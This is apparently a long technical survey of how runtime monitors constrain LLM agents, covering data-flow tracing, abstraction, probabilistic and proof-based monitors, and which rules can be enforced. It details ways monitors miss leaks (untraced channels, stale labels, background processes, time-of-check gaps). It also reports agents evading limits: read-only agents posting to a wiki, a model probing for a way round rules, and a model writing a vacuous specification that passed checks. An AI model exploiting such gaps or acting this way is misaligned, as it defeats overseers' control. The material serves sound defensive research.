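| Overwrites a file after reading one | copy |
| Overwrites a file after reading several, or appends to one | concatenate |
| Prints output for the agent | read, once for each source file |
| Sends data to a server after reading local files | upload, once for each source file |
| Sends data to a server after reading none | send |
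| Saves a server's response in a file | download |
| Renames a file | copy, then delete |

The earlier example of the status report and the company's inventory shows the whole process. The agent, which may upload public files to an outside site but not the inventory, issues three commands:

1. It uploads the report. The tracer records calls that open and read the report, connect to the site and send data. Since the process has read one local file, Isolate infers an upload of the report. The report's label is Public, so the policy allows the upload and the proxy forwards it.
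2. It copies the inventory over the report. The calls open and read one file and write another, from which Isolate infers a copy. No rule forbids this, so Tether commits the new file and changes the report's label to Sensitive.
3. It uploads the report again with the command from step 1. The inferred action is also the same, but the label is now Sensitive. The policy denies the upload and the proxy drops the request.

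The third command looks the same as the first, so whether the monitor blocks it depends entirely on how the second is translated. If the tracer had missed that copy, the report would still be labelled Public and the monitor would have allowed the inventory to leave the company.

### Why the data flow is only approximate

System calls show data entering and leaving a process but not what happens to it in between. Suppose a script reads the inventory and then writes a report. One version always writes "OK". Another writes "OK" if a particular server is in the inventory and "missing" otherwise. When that server is present, the two versions can make the same system calls and produce the same report, yet only the second version's report reveals anything about the inventory.

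To tell the scripts apart, a monitor would have to determine what each would have written if the inventory had been different. A trace of one run does not contain that information, and no general procedure can work it out from the code of an arbitrary program. Comparing the contents of the two files would not be enough either, because a program can compress or encrypt what it copies. Sistla and colleagues therefore say that reconstructing data flow exactly from system calls is undecidable in general.

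Tether cautiously treats everything a process has read as a possible source of whatever it writes later, so it counts both versions of the script as copying the inventory. The harmless version may therefore cause a false alarm when the agent tries to upload its report. Isolate is similarly cautious about destinations. It records one network action for the server's IP address and another for each domain name involved, so that a forged name cannot hide where the data is going.

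Kim and colleagues accept a coarser approximation in FLOWSH, which gives each command one label covering all the programs it starts. This label combines the labels of the agent's context, every file opened for reading and every server contacted. A file counts even if the program opens it without reading any data. FLOWSH labels changed files only when the command ends, so if a build command writes a public log and then reads a confidential setting, the log becomes confidential. Tether avoids some of these false alarms by keeping separate sets for each process, but this requires Isolate to reconstruct correctly how data passed between processes, which FLOWSH does not need to do.

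FLOWSH also counts every web request as an outgoing flow, including one that only fetches a page, since the address of a page can itself contain data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access still managed to post on a public wiki and contact other agents. A catalogue that recorded page requests as simple reads would have assigned the wrong abstract action to what those agents did.

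The tracer can also lose records. In FLOWSH, a component in the operating system's kernel writes each file access to a 64 MiB buffer. If the buffer becomes 75% full, FLOWSH pauses the command until the buffer drains to 25%. If it still fails to record an access, it gives the command the most restrictive label, as though the command might have read any file on the machine. A lost record then leads to a false alarm instead of a missed leak, but only if FLOWSH can detect the loss.

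This observation takes time. Kim and colleagues measured between 412 and 982 milliseconds for a shell call in FLOWSH, compared with 61 to 78 in a permissive sandbox. They attribute most of the difference to monitoring inputs and looking up labels.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes another variant, which intercepts each system call and decides whether to allow it before the kernel carries it out. The monitor can therefore block a harmful part of a command and let the harmless parts run. A preset profile handles common requests. A language model judges the rest, and the system reuses its decisions when the same request recurs. The observations are as concrete as Tether's, but the model's judgement is not a fixed mapping, so it provides a weaker basis for a proof about abstract actions.

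### Testing the translation

Sistla and colleagues give machine-checked proofs that start from abstract actions. They have not proved that Isolate infers the right abstract actions from what an agent does, and they call this mapping a "semantic contract" on which the guarantees depend. The mapping is hard to get right on Linux because a program can move the same data in many ways. It can use a standard copying utility, pass the data through a chain of other programs, or have the kernel transfer it directly. Isolate has to recognise all of these as the same flow.

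The main check is fuzzing, which means running the software on many randomly generated cases. Each case starts from a graph of how data moves from labelled files, through intermediate ones, to a final action that the policy guards. The fuzzer turns the graph into two traces. It writes the reference trace directly as abstract actions, so the correct translation is known in advance. To produce the other trace, it chooses a random real mechanism for each step, assembles a shell script, runs the script in the sandbox and collects the actions that Isolate infers. The monitor then evaluates both traces with the same policy and starting labels.

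For example, the graph might copy the inventory into a temporary file, copy that file into the report, and then upload the report. The reference trace is two copies and an upload, and the policy denies the upload. The script might make the first copy through a pipeline of three programs and the second through a direct transfer in the kernel. If Isolate missed the second copy, the report would keep its public label and the monitor would allow the upload, so the difference between the two decisions would expose the fault. The fuzzer also obtains the final labels from both traces, which can reveal an error that did not affect the decision.

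The fuzzer can choose only from mechanisms that its designers included. Adversarial testing, in which a language model tried to get past the monitor, exposed further gaps in the tracing, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 40% to 0% over three iterations of the system. This drop shows that the known gaps are closed. It is much weaker evidence about how many unknown gaps remain, because the final figure comes from ten tasks, and a second language model screened out any action that it judged to be beyond the system's scope.

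### What each method has to trust

Both methods need every action to go through the monitor, and beyond that they trust different things.

| Job | Wu and colleagues | Sistla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the action | schema validator and parser | kernel, system-call tracer, network proxy |
| Translating it | fixed dictionary | Isolate |
| Checking it | solver, safety rules, recorded state values | policy, Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime |
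| Carrying it out | tools that do exactly what their entries describe | file-system layer and proxy, which release or discard the effects |

Wu and colleagues describe their trusted base as minimal, and they list few components. Their list omits the tools, but the fidelity assumption requires trusting them too. In a large deployment, the tools could easily amount to more code than everything else that must be trusted. Sistla and colleagues explicitly trust more software, but they don't need to trust the programs that the agent runs.

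Some failures are easy to notice, such as when a payload outside the schema is rejected, or an overcautious label blocks an upload and somebody complains. The dangerous failures cause no rejection or blocked upload. With declared actions, the typical dangerous failure is a tool that does more than its entry describes. Tether would catch many of these on the local machine. For example, if a file-search program also changed a folder's permissions, the tracer would record the change.

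Tether can fail silently when data moves by a path the tracer does not follow, which leaves a label too low. Sistla and colleagues block the untraced channels they know about. Isolate also drops some records on purpose, such as reads of the standard system files that every program opens when it starts, because reporting them all would swamp the policy with irrelevant actions. Each filter depends on someone's judgement that the omitted reads are harmless, and a mistaken judgement would raise no alarm.

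System calls also show only what happens on the agent's own computer. Tether can detect that a payment request went to a bank's server, but not that the bank added a fee. For remote services, a monitor has to rely on a declaration of what the service does. An agent that edits files and pays invoices therefore needs both kinds of translation, and its record of money spent can be no more accurate than the catalogue entry for the payment service.

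## When the next abstract state is determined, and when it is not

After the monitor translates a command into an abstract action, it must determine the next abstract state. In a deterministic model, such as the one Wu and colleagues define with their transition function δ, the current attributes and the action allow only one next state. Such a function is easy to define, because any lookup table with one answer per entry is deterministic, even if the answers are wrong. It is harder to define one that the real system follows. This is possible only if situations with the same attributes lead, under the same abstract action, to situations with the same attributes.

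### The condition

Let x be a concrete state, c a command that the monitor translates into the abstract action a, and x′ the concrete state after c has run. As before, h is the abstraction map, which gives the attributes of a concrete state. The condition is

h(x′) = δ(h(x), a)

for every reachable x and every command c that counts as a. A diagram shows the same thing:

```
              a
   h(x)  ---------->  h(x′)
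     ^                  ^
   h |                  | h
     |                  |
     x   ---------->    x′
              c
```

An observer can get from the bottom left to the top right either by running the command and then looking up the attributes, or by looking up the attributes and then applying the rule. The square commutes if both routes always end at the same abstract state. Stated without δ, the condition is that if x and y have the same attributes, and the commands run in them count as the same abstract action, then x′ and y′ must have the same attributes. If two real situations break this condition, no table can give the correct next abstract state for both.

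For some attributes, the current value and the operation are enough to determine the next value. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke and colleagues replace numbers in a circuit with their remainders after division by a fixed integer. This works for addition because, for example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, so 17 + 25 and 7 + 5 both end in 2. Knowing only whether a total exceeds 500 is not enough. Totals of 50 and 450 are both under the limit, but adding 100 takes only the second over it. A payment monitor therefore has to store the total itself, even though its rule depends only on whether the total exceeds the limit. Clarke and colleagues note that if the abstract values determine the abstract result of every operation in a program, the abstraction is exact, meaning that a formula in their temporal logic is true of the model if and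 only if it is true of the original system.

*Automated Verification of Propositional Agent Abstraction for Classical Planning* (Luo, 2023) shows how a model checker can test the condition for a finite system. In Luo's setting, an abstract action may cover several real steps, as "move to table" covers unstacking a block and putting it down. He requires that if an abstract step is possible from one concrete state, it is possible from every reachable state with the same attributes. He also requires that, from any one concrete state, all the procedures that count as the same action end with the same attributes. A model can therefore fail because its state omits an attribute or because its action omits an argument, such as the amount in a "pay" action. Baheri and Wei turn this into a design rule that the state must include anything relevant that the action leaves out. Luo's test needs a complete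 description of the concrete system, which is available for stacked blocks but not for a shell.

### An example that fails

Suppose the state has one attribute, whether the session is clean or tainted. The agent can read a status report and upload files to an outside site, and a rule forbids uploads from tainted sessions. The report is normally public, but in one session out of 20, someone has pasted the company's inventory into it before the agent starts.

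Every session begins clean, because the agent has read nothing yet. After the agent reads the report, 19 of the 20 sessions should still be clean and one should be tainted, even though the abstract state and the action were the same in all of them. If the table's entry for reading is "clean", the monitor misses a leak, and if it is "tainted", the monitor blocks harmless uploads.

Designers have four ways to repair such a model:

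| Repair | State after reading the report in a clean session |
|---|---|
| Add the attribute "report is sensitive" | tainted if the attribute is true, otherwise clean |
| Take the worst case | tainted |
| Allow several next states | clean or tainted |
| Attach probabilities | clean 95%, tainted 5% |

### Adding an attribute

With the extra attribute there are four states instead of two, and the monitor blocks uploads only in the one session where it should. But the new attribute also needs an update rule. If the agent can copy another file over the report, whether the report is sensitive afterwards depends on whether that file is, so the state must also record the sensitivity of every file the agent might copy. Attributes must be added until the current state and the action determine the next value of each one.

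Sistla and colleagues ensure that the next abstract state is determined by using Tether's map of labels, whose update rules use only labels already in the state. The starting labels still come from a list of patterns that a person wrote. If the list marks the report as public on the day it contains the inventory, every later update will follow the rules correctly but build on a wrong starting label.

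### Taking the worst case

The worst-case table counts every read of the report as tainting. It keeps the model at two states and never misses a leak, but it blocks uploads in all 20 sessions, 19 of them needlessly. Tether does something similar on a smaller scale when it joins the labels of all the files a script has read.

Such a model gives up the equality in the condition for something weaker:

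h(x′) ⊑ δ(h(x), a)

The symbol ⊑ means "no more restrictive than", so the model may overstate a label but never understate it. For this to hold over a long run, a higher starting label must never produce a lower result, and joins have that property. Suppose the monitor's current state s is at least as high as the real one, so h(x) ⊑ s. Then h(x′) ⊑ δ(h(x), a) ⊑ δ(s, a), so the monitor's next state is also at least as high as the real one. By induction, this holds for the whole run.

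Overstating a label is cautious only if the rules get stricter as labels rise, as rules about uploads do. One rule in Tether's sample policy gets looser as a file's label rises. Outside a few scratch folders, the agent may write to a file only if the file's label is at least as high as the label on everything the agent has read. Suppose a script reads the inventory and then writes just "OK" to a shared log. Tether now labels the log Sensitive, although the correct label is still Public. An agent that has read sensitive data may then write to the log, which the rule would have blocked under the correct label. Tether would still stop the agent from uploading the log, but a colleague who opens it could see what the agent wrote. A worst-case model therefore requires checking each rule as well as each update.

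### Allowing several next states

Instead of choosing one answer, the model can keep both. In what Clarke and colleagues call existential abstraction, the model has a step from s to s′ exactly when the real system has at least one step that fits:

s → s′ if and only if there are x and x′ with h(x) = s, h(x′) = s′ and x → x′

This is the most precise model that a given h allows, because removing any step would omit something the real system can do. A model simulates the real system if it can match every real step in this way. The soundness argument for safety properties relies on simulation, while determinism is convenient but not required.

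In the example, a program that checks the model follows both branches after a read. It finds that the rule against tainted uploads prevents the leak on each, and that the clean branch still allows an upload, which the worst-case model had ruled out. Enforcing the rule is harder while the agent is running, because the monitor has to determine which branch the agent is on. If it can scan the report for inventory entries, it can discard one branch. Otherwise it has to track the set {clean, tainted} and permit only what is safe in both states, so it blocks the same 20 sessions as before.

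The model can also join steps that belong to different situations. It allows a run in which the agent reads the report and stays clean, then reads the same unchanged report again and becomes tainted. No real session does this, so a run in the model doesn't prove that the agent could carry it out. In both *Model Checking and Abstraction* and *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke and colleagues therefore guarantee only statements about all runs. If no run in the model leaks the inventory, no run of the real system does either, but the real system may have no run that finishes the task even if the model has one.

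### Attaching probabilities

A designer who has logs can add the frequency of each outcome to the model. Recording that a read taints the session 5% of the time, for example, is more informative than recording only that the session may end up clean or tainted. But the designer can then conclude only that an unsafe outcome is rare, rather than impossible, and has to trust that the frequencies will stay the same.

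*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor on this idea. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The abstract state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. From recorded runs, ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In this example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turns the stove on at the next step with probability 31/184, or 16.85%.

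ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, so that those missing from the logs don't get a probability of zero. If the logs show 96 transitions out of a state with four possible successors, one of which never occurred, that successor gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(96 + 4) = 1%. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

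In simulated household tasks, an unmonitored agent running on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38%. Halting it whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behavior to 2.60% and completion to 10.42%. Issuing a warning at the same threshold instead resulted in 14.07% unsafe behavior and 47.74% completion. In driving simulations, higher thresholds raised more false alarms. A threshold of 0.3 raised none on safe drives, while 0.5 raised them on 75% of those drives and 0.7 on all of them.

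Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Markov assumption may fail if the attributes are too coarse, and their stove example shows how. An agent that has been away for one minute has the same three attribute values as one that has been away for nine. With one-minute steps, only the second agent can pass the limit on its next step, but the chain has to give both the same probability of doing so. For traffic rules with a deadline, they add the missing attribute, a countdown. A rule that a car must move off within 100 control cycles of a green light needs 101 countdown values, plus one state for "no deadline running" and one for "violated", which multiplies the size of the chain by up to 103.

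They also give a formula for how many runs it takes to make the chain's estimates reliable. For the household tasks, the formula gives between 530 and 100,000 runs, but they used 30 per task. Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only the error from limited data, not the error from a bad choice of attributes.

### Abstract Markovness

ProbGuard's chain describes the agent and its surroundings together. The 16.85% reflects one agent's habits, so it would need fresh logs if the owner replaced the language model. Baheri and Wei separate the two. They let the agent choose its action in any way at all and attach probabilities only to what the action does. Their main assumption, which they call abstract Markovness, is

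Pr(next state is s′ | whole history, a) = P(s′ | s, a)

where s is the current abstract state. Once the attributes and the action are known, the rest of the transcript must contain no further information about what happens next. The commuting square is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

The assumption has to hold for any history-dependent choice of action, because an agent can use information that the model lacks. Suppose the abstract state doesn't record the report's contents, and 5% of logged uploads leaked the inventory. An agent that pastes the inventory into the report and then uploads it leaks the inventory every time, even though the model predicts a 5% chance of a leak from that state. The model can also overestimate risk. The model with the 5% chance of taint treats each read as a new draw, so its predicted chance of a tainted session after ten reads is 1 − 0.95¹⁰,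 or about 40%. If the report does not change between reads, the true chance is still 5%.

Few abstractions will satisfy the equation perfectly, so Baheri and Wei work out the cost of a small violation. Take any two histories that end in the same abstract state, and compare the probabilities of each next state under the same action. Let η be the largest total difference that can occur. Over a task of T steps, the bound on the probability of harm then rises by at most

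Tη / 2

The half is there because probability moved from one outcome to another counts twice in the total. For example, changing 95% and 5% to 94.5% and 5.5% moves half a percentage point and gives η = 0.01.

In their file-system sandbox, a task has up to 10 steps and the risk budget is 0.05. An η of 0.01 can therefore use up the entire budget, since 10 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.05. Their grid example leaves room for an even smaller η, at most 0.0035, because the certified risk is already 0.072 against a budget of 0.10 over 16 steps. In the upload example, one history makes a leak certain and another makes it impossible, so η is 2, its largest possible value, and the allowance is useless.

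### Testing the assumption on logs

If the attributes are good enough, the previous abstract state should not help to predict the next one once the current state and action are known. Baheri and Wei test this for each pair of state and action with enough data, comparing the outcomes that followed different previous states. In the sandbox, none of the 15 testable pairs showed a dependence. When they deleted the attribute that records whether the agent has confirmation for its change, 4 of the 7 testable pairs failed the test, which shows that it can detect a missing attribute.

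The test cannot detect a small difference. With all the attributes in place, the largest difference it measured in the sandbox was 0.08, below the 0.20 or so that Baheri and Wei found chance alone could produce when they shuffled the data. But the whole risk budget allows an η of only 0.01, a twentieth of that noise level. Since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, measuring an η that small would take roughly 400 times as much data, or about 1.6 million episodes instead of 4,000.

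Looking further back makes the shortage worse. When Baheri and Wei took the previous action into account as well as the previous state, the number of testable pairs on the grid fell from 160 to none, and the number of failures in the sandbox without the confirmation attribute fell from four to two. The test also can't assess pairs that the logged agent never visited, or detect a dependence on events longer ago. Baheri and Wei conclude that it "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". Engineers therefore have to justify a set of attributes mainly from their knowledge of what each tool does.

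### A model that fits the logs too well

Good attributes are not enough if the probabilities come from one well-behaved agent. That was the flaw in the naive filter described earlier, which certified zero risk in the sandbox and then failed against an adversary in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei compared it with four other filters built from the same logs:

| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | State–action pairs forbidden |
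|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies taken as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The certificate may well be accurate for the logged agent, but it does not protect against any other agent. Forbidding anything rare is safe, but it rules out most of what an agent could do.

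Baheri and Wei's filter combines probabilities with the worst case. For each pair it considers every set of probabilities within a margin β of the observed frequencies and assumes the most dangerous one. At 95% confidence the margin is

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / 0.05 ) )

where n is the number of observations, k the number of possible results and R the number of pairs. With 4,000 observations, two possible results and 96 pairs, β is about 0.064, so the calculation can shift up to 3.2 percentage points towards the worse result. If a pair has too few observations, the filter allows any probabilities at all over the results that the engineer listed. If one of those results is harmful, the filter treats the harm as certain. This protects against hazards missing from the logs, provided that they are on the engineer's list.

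### The language model as an arbitrary source of actions

A proof that holds for any agent must assume that the language model can propose any action. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) encode this assumption in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the language model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of the type Action. The checker then has to prove the safety policy for every value the procedure could return, at every step. Verification researchers call this treatment of the model "havoc".

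Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework with four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read only inside a workspace folder, call only approved tools and take no more than a maximum number of steps. The proof links the program to an abstract model with a square much like the one above, in which every step of the program must have a matching step in the model under the same action. The squares form a chain from the starting state, so every run of the program has a matching run in the model, and the program obeys the policy because the model does. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

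Baheri and Wei treat the agent in the same spirit. Their filter computes the probability of harm within k steps from state s as

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The sum averages over what the environment might do, while the maximum assumes that the agent always picks the worst permitted action. The calculation does not use any estimate of the agent's intentions. The filter did not need refitting when live language models were put behind it.

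Under this treatment, the proof covers every possible action, so all the safety has to come from the limits on what those actions can do. Moon and Varshney point out that if one of the actions is a general shell, the guarantee is only as good as whatever confines the shell. They also assume that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

A proof over all actions can also succeed because the attribute it checks never changes. Such an attribute's next value is always determined, but monitoring it provides no information. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the formal specification from a template, and in one test the template had no field that suited the program. When Claude could see the program's code, it never wrote to the nearest field, so the field was always empty and the safety condition on it was true in every reachable state. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification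 passed three automated checks meant to catch weak specifications.

### When others change the environment

On a shared system, the state may change between one of the agent's actions and the next, though we have assumed so far that it does not. Suppose an account holds 500 and the monitor checks that a payment of 300 will not overdraw it. If a colleague withdraws 400 before the payment goes through, the account ends up 200 overdrawn. The rule for payments was correct, but the monitor applied it to an out-of-date balance.

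Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 simulated office, travel and banking tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

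One of Lilienthal and Hong's defences is a small state machine. GPT-4o labels the pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use, and the machine halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. The machine caught only 25% of the risky tasks when it tracked the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% when it tracked the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to its using only tool descriptions, and not the user's request or the agent's plan. In this section's terms, its state omits attributes that affect whether a pair is risky.

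A more direct remedy is to combine the check and the use in a single tool, so that the language model does not run between them. In a simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, which leaves an attacker much less time but does not rule out an attack. All of Lilienthal and Hong's defences together reduced the share of executed runs that contained the weakness from 12% to 8%.

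To account for other people cautiously, the model can let the environment change any attribute they can affect between any two of the agent's actions. An invariant must then hold after those changes too. This can undo the benefit of adding attributes. If colleagues can paste anything into the status report at any time, "report is sensitive" could become true at any moment, so the monitor must treat the report as sensitive unless it inspects it as the agent reads it. Tether does not model such changes. It updates its labels from the agent's own traced commands, so a colleague's edit leaves the old label in place. The agent's commands can also make untraced changes if they start a background program that keeps running after the tracing stops. Tether pauses such programs when the command ends, and a policy can forbid them.

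Probabilities help with random interference. If colleagues edit the report at a steady rate, regardless of what the agent has been doing, their edits become part of P. An attacker who watches the agent and chooses when to interfere does not act at a steady rate, and Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity.

Rules are safer when they depend on attributes that only monitored actions can change. "This agent has sent 300 today" remains true whatever anyone else does with the account, so the monitor can use its own records to enforce a daily limit of 500 on the agent. Because others can change the balance, the monitor can prevent an overdraft only if the bank checks the balance and makes the payment in one step.

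## Turning safety rules into state invariants

Many safety rules depend on past events. For example, an agent must not use the public network after reading the confidential database, or deploy a program before somebody has approved it. An invariant concerns only the current state, so the designer turns such a rule into an invariant by adding an attribute that records the relevant history.

### Memory attributes

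A memory attribute needs a starting value and a rule for updating it:

| Rule about the history | Attribute | Start | Update | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upload after reading a secret | tainted | no | becomes "yes" when the agent reads a secret | upload only if not tainted |
| No more than $100 spent in a day | spent | 0 | adds the amount of each payment | spent ≤ 100 |
| No deployment before approval | approved | no | becomes "yes" when the reviewer approves | deploy only if approved |

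The spending condition is already a condition on a state. The other two restrict what the agent may do in a state, but adding one attribute lets us express them as a condition on states too. Let "violated" start as "no" and become "yes" if the agent uploads while tainted or deploys without approval. The invariant is that "violated" is "no" in every reachable state. This works for any rule whose violations the monitor can detect as they happen.

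The attribute must distinguish two histories if some later action would be acceptable after one but not the other. A session that has read one secret faces the same restrictions as a session that has read fifty, so a yes-or-no taint flag is enough for both. For a spending rule, the attribute must record the total, because different totals leave different amounts to spend.

The update rule for the approval latch is easy to get wrong. If the agent edits a program after the reviewer approves it, the latch stays at "yes" even though nobody has approved the edited version. The designer has to clear the latch at every edit or store which version the reviewer saw.

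A memory attribute should also record what happened, not what the agent proposed or claimed. If the monitor refuses a $50 payment, the total must not include it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) uses a state machine to track which steps of a simulated procurement project are done. The machine marks a step as done only when a valid receipt arrives, and ignores the agent's claims to have finished.

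Their experiment also shows why the memory belongs in the monitor and not just in the agent's prompt. The agent had to carry out each step when asked and repeat it only if the user ordered a repeat. Working from the conversation alone, the model Qwen3-235B completed 38% of episodes without an error. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction each turn, such as "already done", raised it to 84%. When the state machine also refused actions that conflicted with its record, the figure was 98%. In one episode, the agent ordered an insurance certificate again even though the checklist showed it had already obtained one. These runs used the model without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the instruction alone did about as well as enforcement, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

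### The office network in full

The office-network model of Wu and colleagues has a zone Z (inside or outside), a taint T and a privilege level. Five rules, which they call axioms, govern a step from one state to the next, where a prime marks the value after the step:

- **A.** The agent can read confidential data only from inside.
- **B.** After a confidential read, the session is tainted.
- **C.** The agent cannot use the public network from inside.
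- **D.** If the session is tainted, the next zone is not outside: T ⇒ Z′ ≠ outside.
- **E.** Only a session with the highest privilege can change the rules.

Axiom E does not involve the zone or the taint, so four states matter here. The table gives the result of each operation in each state, assuming that reading does not change the session's zone and nothing removes a taint.

| State | Read the database | Use the public network | Switch zone |
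|---|---|---|---|
| inside, clean | becomes inside, tainted | refused (C) | becomes outside, clean |
| outside, clean | refused (A) | no change | becomes inside, clean |
| inside, tainted | no change | refused (C) | refused (D) |
| outside, tainted | refused (A) | refused (D) | becomes inside, tainted |

A session starts inside and clean. From there it can reach the states in the first three rows. Those rows permit five moves in total, and none leads to the fourth state, outside and tainted, so that state is unreachable.

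Axiom D alone does not establish this. It restricts the next zone of a session that is tainted already, so it has no bearing on a clean session outside that reads the database and becomes tainted where it stands. Axiom A excludes that case. The condition that the designer wants is a state invariant:

T ⇒ Z = inside

The invariant holds at the start because the session is clean. Suppose it holds in some state and the session is tainted after the next step. If the session was tainted before the step, Axiom D keeps it inside. If it was clean, the step must have been a confidential read, which Axiom A permits only from inside, and reading does not change the zone. The invariant holds after the step in both cases, so it is inductive.

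A monitor could also check the invariant directly by computing the next state and refusing the action if that state is both outside and tainted. This would block a read while the session is outside and an attempt to leave once it is tainted, so the single check could replace Axioms A and D.

An agent that uses the public network must be outside (Axiom C), and a session that is outside is clean (the invariant). A clean session has never read the database, because nothing removes a taint. The agent therefore never uses the public network after a confidential read, which is the original rule about history.

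The argument relies twice on the table's assumptions, which are not among the five axioms. An action that read the database and moved the session outside in one step would satisfy all five axioms, and so would an action that cleared the taint while the session was inside. Wu and colleagues describe the taint as irreversible, but their formula for Axiom B requires only that it be present immediately after a read, so the transition function has to preserve it from then on.

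In the 12-round trial described earlier, the language model passed through all three reachable states. Before it read the database, Axiom C had stopped it from contacting the internet from inside, and Axiom A had stopped it from reading the database from outside. After it read the database, Axiom D stopped it from leaving. It tried to find a way around the rules, failed, and gave up, calling its position a "catch-22". This single run with one model illustrates the state machine, but it is the induction that proves no other sequence of moves would have worked.

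### The safety theorem

Wu and colleagues generalise this reasoning in a theorem. Suppose the starting state s₀ satisfies the safety rules Φ. The agent, which may be an adversary, can submit any finite sequence of payloads j₁, …, jₙ, which are structured records that declare its actions. If every action goes through the monitor, every state s₀, s₁, …, sₙ satisfies Φ.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions.

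The designer asserts that the start state s₀ satisfies Φ. The values recorded in s₀ must also match the real session. If somebody pastes database records into the agent's prompt before the session begins, s₀ wrongly records the session as "clean".

For the inductive step, suppose that sₖ satisfies Φ and that the agent submits a payload j. The solver checks whether sₖ, the formula for j and Φ can be true together. This step assumes that the agent cannot alter the rules or the recorded state, which Wu and colleagues call Immutable Axioms. Otherwise the agent could clear its own taint before asking to leave.

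If the three cannot all be true, the monitor blocks the action and the state remains sₖ, which satisfies Φ by hypothesis. This holds only if the monitor controls every route to the outside world and nobody else changes the relevant attributes in the meantime.

If the three can be true together, the action is permitted, and the proof has to show that the real next state satisfies Φ. The solver has checked only a formula, so to reach a conclusion about the real system, the proof relies on the fidelity assumption that the tool does exactly what its formula describes. If the tool does anything more, the induction continues as before, but every later step uses a record that may be wrong.

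A solver that finds the three conditions consistent has found one acceptable next state, but safety requires every possible next state to be acceptable. If the formula for a maintenance script does not specify the zone in which the session ends, the solver can set the zone to "inside" and approve the script, even though the session may end outside. Fixing the next value of every attribute in each formula, including those the action does not change, prevents this error. Wu and colleagues define their transition function as deterministic, so each action has only one next state, but whoever writes the catalogue has to make the formulas match that definition.

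The theorem is about conditions on individual states, whereas Axioms A to E relate a state, an action and the next state. Applying the theorem to the office network therefore requires a condition on states, such as the invariant above.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a run and halting it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must decide whether to halt after seeing only a finite beginning of the run. If that beginning could still continue into an acceptable run, halting may stop an agent that would have complied. If the monitor waits, it needs a later point at which no continuation could make the run acceptable, and only safety properties guarantee that every violation has such a point.

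Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the result to agents, whose monitors can refuse one action and let the run continue. An email or a payment cannot be undone, so the monitor has to decide before the action takes effect. Ray requires the monitor to be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposed actions leads to a violation, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters an action in a run that complies.

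Call a history acceptable if it has not yet broken the rule beyond repair. Ray proves that a monitor can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor's memory can recognise the acceptable histories. (The rule must also permit at least one run.)

To prove one direction, we construct a monitor that updates its memory as actions take effect and refuses any action that would make the history unacceptable. The monitor allows only acceptable histories and never interferes with a compliant run.

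For the other direction, suppose that a rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run x with no point of no return, so every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of some compliant run. Let the agent propose the actions of x one at a time. At each step, the history so far followed by the proposed action is the beginning of some compliant run, so a transparent monitor has to allow the action. The monitor therefore allows all of x, which breaks the rule, so it is not sound. Ray shows that neither deciding at random nor replacing a proposed action with a different one avoids this problem.

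A finite state machine has limited memory, so it cannot enforce some safety properties exactly. One example is the rule that an agent may never issue more refunds than it has made sales. A machine with N states must be in the same state after two different numbers of sales, say i and j, with i smaller than j. It therefore treats j refunds the same way in both cases, although they are acceptable only after j sales, and either blocks a legitimate refund or allows a forbidden one. A counter without an upper limit solves the problem. A counter that stops at 100 also works if the owner can accept false alarms. After 150 sales, it allows 100 refunds and refuses the other 50.

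Ray uses a richer memory than a finite machine's, with stored values and separate counters. For example, to cap daily payments to each recipient, the monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and day, using the date from a trusted clock. The clock must be trusted because an agent that could influence it could reset the total.

The theorem also assumes that the monitor has the facts it needs. Simple arithmetic can show whether a payment exceeds a cap, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and in practice a fallible classifier makes that decision. Ray tested 23 language models as judges of whether short instructions were legitimate or malicious. When he calibrated one of them, Gemma 2 9B, to miss at most 10% of the malicious instructions, it blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. Such a judge's errors carry over into any memory attribute whose updates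 depend on it.

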